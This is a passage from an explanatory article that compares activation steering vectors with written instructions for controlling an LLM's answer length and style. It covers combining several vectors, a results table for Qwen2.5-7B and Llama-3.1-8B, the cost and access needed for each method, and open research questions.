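People who want a short answer usually want other qualities too, such as a formal tone or no jargon. They can request all of these in a one-sentence prompt. Steering needs a separate vector for each property, and the vectors can interfere with each other.

Suppose u is a unit vector for brevity and w is a unit vector for friendliness, and friendly answers tend to be longer, so that w · u = −0.5. Adding both with a coefficient of 4 moves the activations along u by 4 + 4 × (−0.5) = 2, half the intended distance. One solution is to remove w's component along u before adding w, as Xu did with the direction of the token "Imagine". The activations then move the full distance along u, but the friendliness vector loses whatever that component contributed.

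*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* tests this and other ways of combining vectors, using 36 writing styles in two models. The styles include short, punchy sentences and long, flowing ones, but not overall length. The table shows the results of steering two styles at once. Both scores are out of 100, and the change in expression is relative to steering each style alone.

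| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: change in expression | Qwen2.5-7B: coherence | Llama-3.1-8B: change in expression | Llama-3.1-8B: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the overlap, then add | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Add at different layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average the tuned vectors | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average unit vectors, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
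| Average unit vectors, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method weakened the styles, and only averaging unit vectors kept the text coherent. With four styles at once, most methods left no sign of the styles or moved the text away from them.

Averaging preserves coherence partly because it weakens each vector. For Llama at layer 16, the total coefficient was 4, so when four vectors are averaged, each gets a coefficient of 1. Bhandari and Wade needed a coefficient of 6 at that layer to shorten Llama's answers by 30 per cent, so a brevity vector with a coefficient of 1 would probably have little effect.

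Stolfo and colleagues had more success steering Phi-3 Mini for length and format at once. They added each vector at its own layer, and compliance with both improved. The study of writing styles may have had less success because its search for the strongest setting often pushed each vector's coefficient close to the coherence limit. Two such vectors can easily exceed that limit together, so the coefficients need retuning for each combination.

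The same study found that many vectors lost much of their effect when moved from general questions to summaries and emails. The styles that worked best in both models were those that affect the whole text, such as bullet points and a formal tone, while rhyme and screenplay format were among the worst. Verbosity affects the whole text too, so it may be one of the easier properties to steer.

### Cost and access

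Steering and prompting both add so little computation that it hardly matters when choosing between them. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering at one layer adds 4,096 operations to the roughly 16 billion the model already performs for each token. A ten-word instruction adds about a dozen tokens to the prompt, and the model processes them once.

The two methods differ more in preparation time. Rewording an instruction takes seconds, but a steering vector has to be built and tuned. Stolfo and colleagues needed only 50 requests to build their conciseness vector, but choosing the layer and coefficient takes longer. The tuning procedure in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* can require a judge model to score about 100 answers for each writing style, and it has to be repeated for every new model.

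Steering is often not an option because it requires access to the model's activations. Companies that offer a model only through a chat window or an API generally don't expose these, so their customers can't add a vector, though they can still ask for a shorter or longer answer.

A vector also stays active whatever the user writes. This helps when the model has drifted from an instruction given at the start of a long conversation. The drawback is that a brevity vector can also shorten an answer when the user asks for a full explanation.

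### Choosing between them

An instruction is the better choice when the limit is a specific number, when the user wants several properties at once, or when the desired length changes from one request to the next. A vector is worth trying when an open-weight model keeps failing to follow a clear instruction, or when an application needs a gradual adjustment that wording can't provide. When adding a vector, it makes sense to keep the instruction and start with a small coefficient. Steering is also useful for studying how a model controls length, even where an instruction would work better.

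None of these studies compares a conciseness vector with a written instruction at the same average answer length to see which keeps more correct claims, and that comparison would settle the question for length. Stolfo and colleagues compared how much each method lowers quality, but they point out that a coefficient of 20 doesn't correspond to any particular sentence limit. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) tests sentence-level length control, but it keeps the instruction in the prompt while steering.

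None of the studies compares a verbosity vector with a request for more detail, tests whether steering keeps answers short late in a long conversation, or combines a length vector with one for tone. They also don't compare steering with a better-worded instruction. A fair experiment would tune both on the same development prompts, trying perhaps ten wordings and ten coefficients, and then test the best wording, the best coefficient, and the two together on new prompts.
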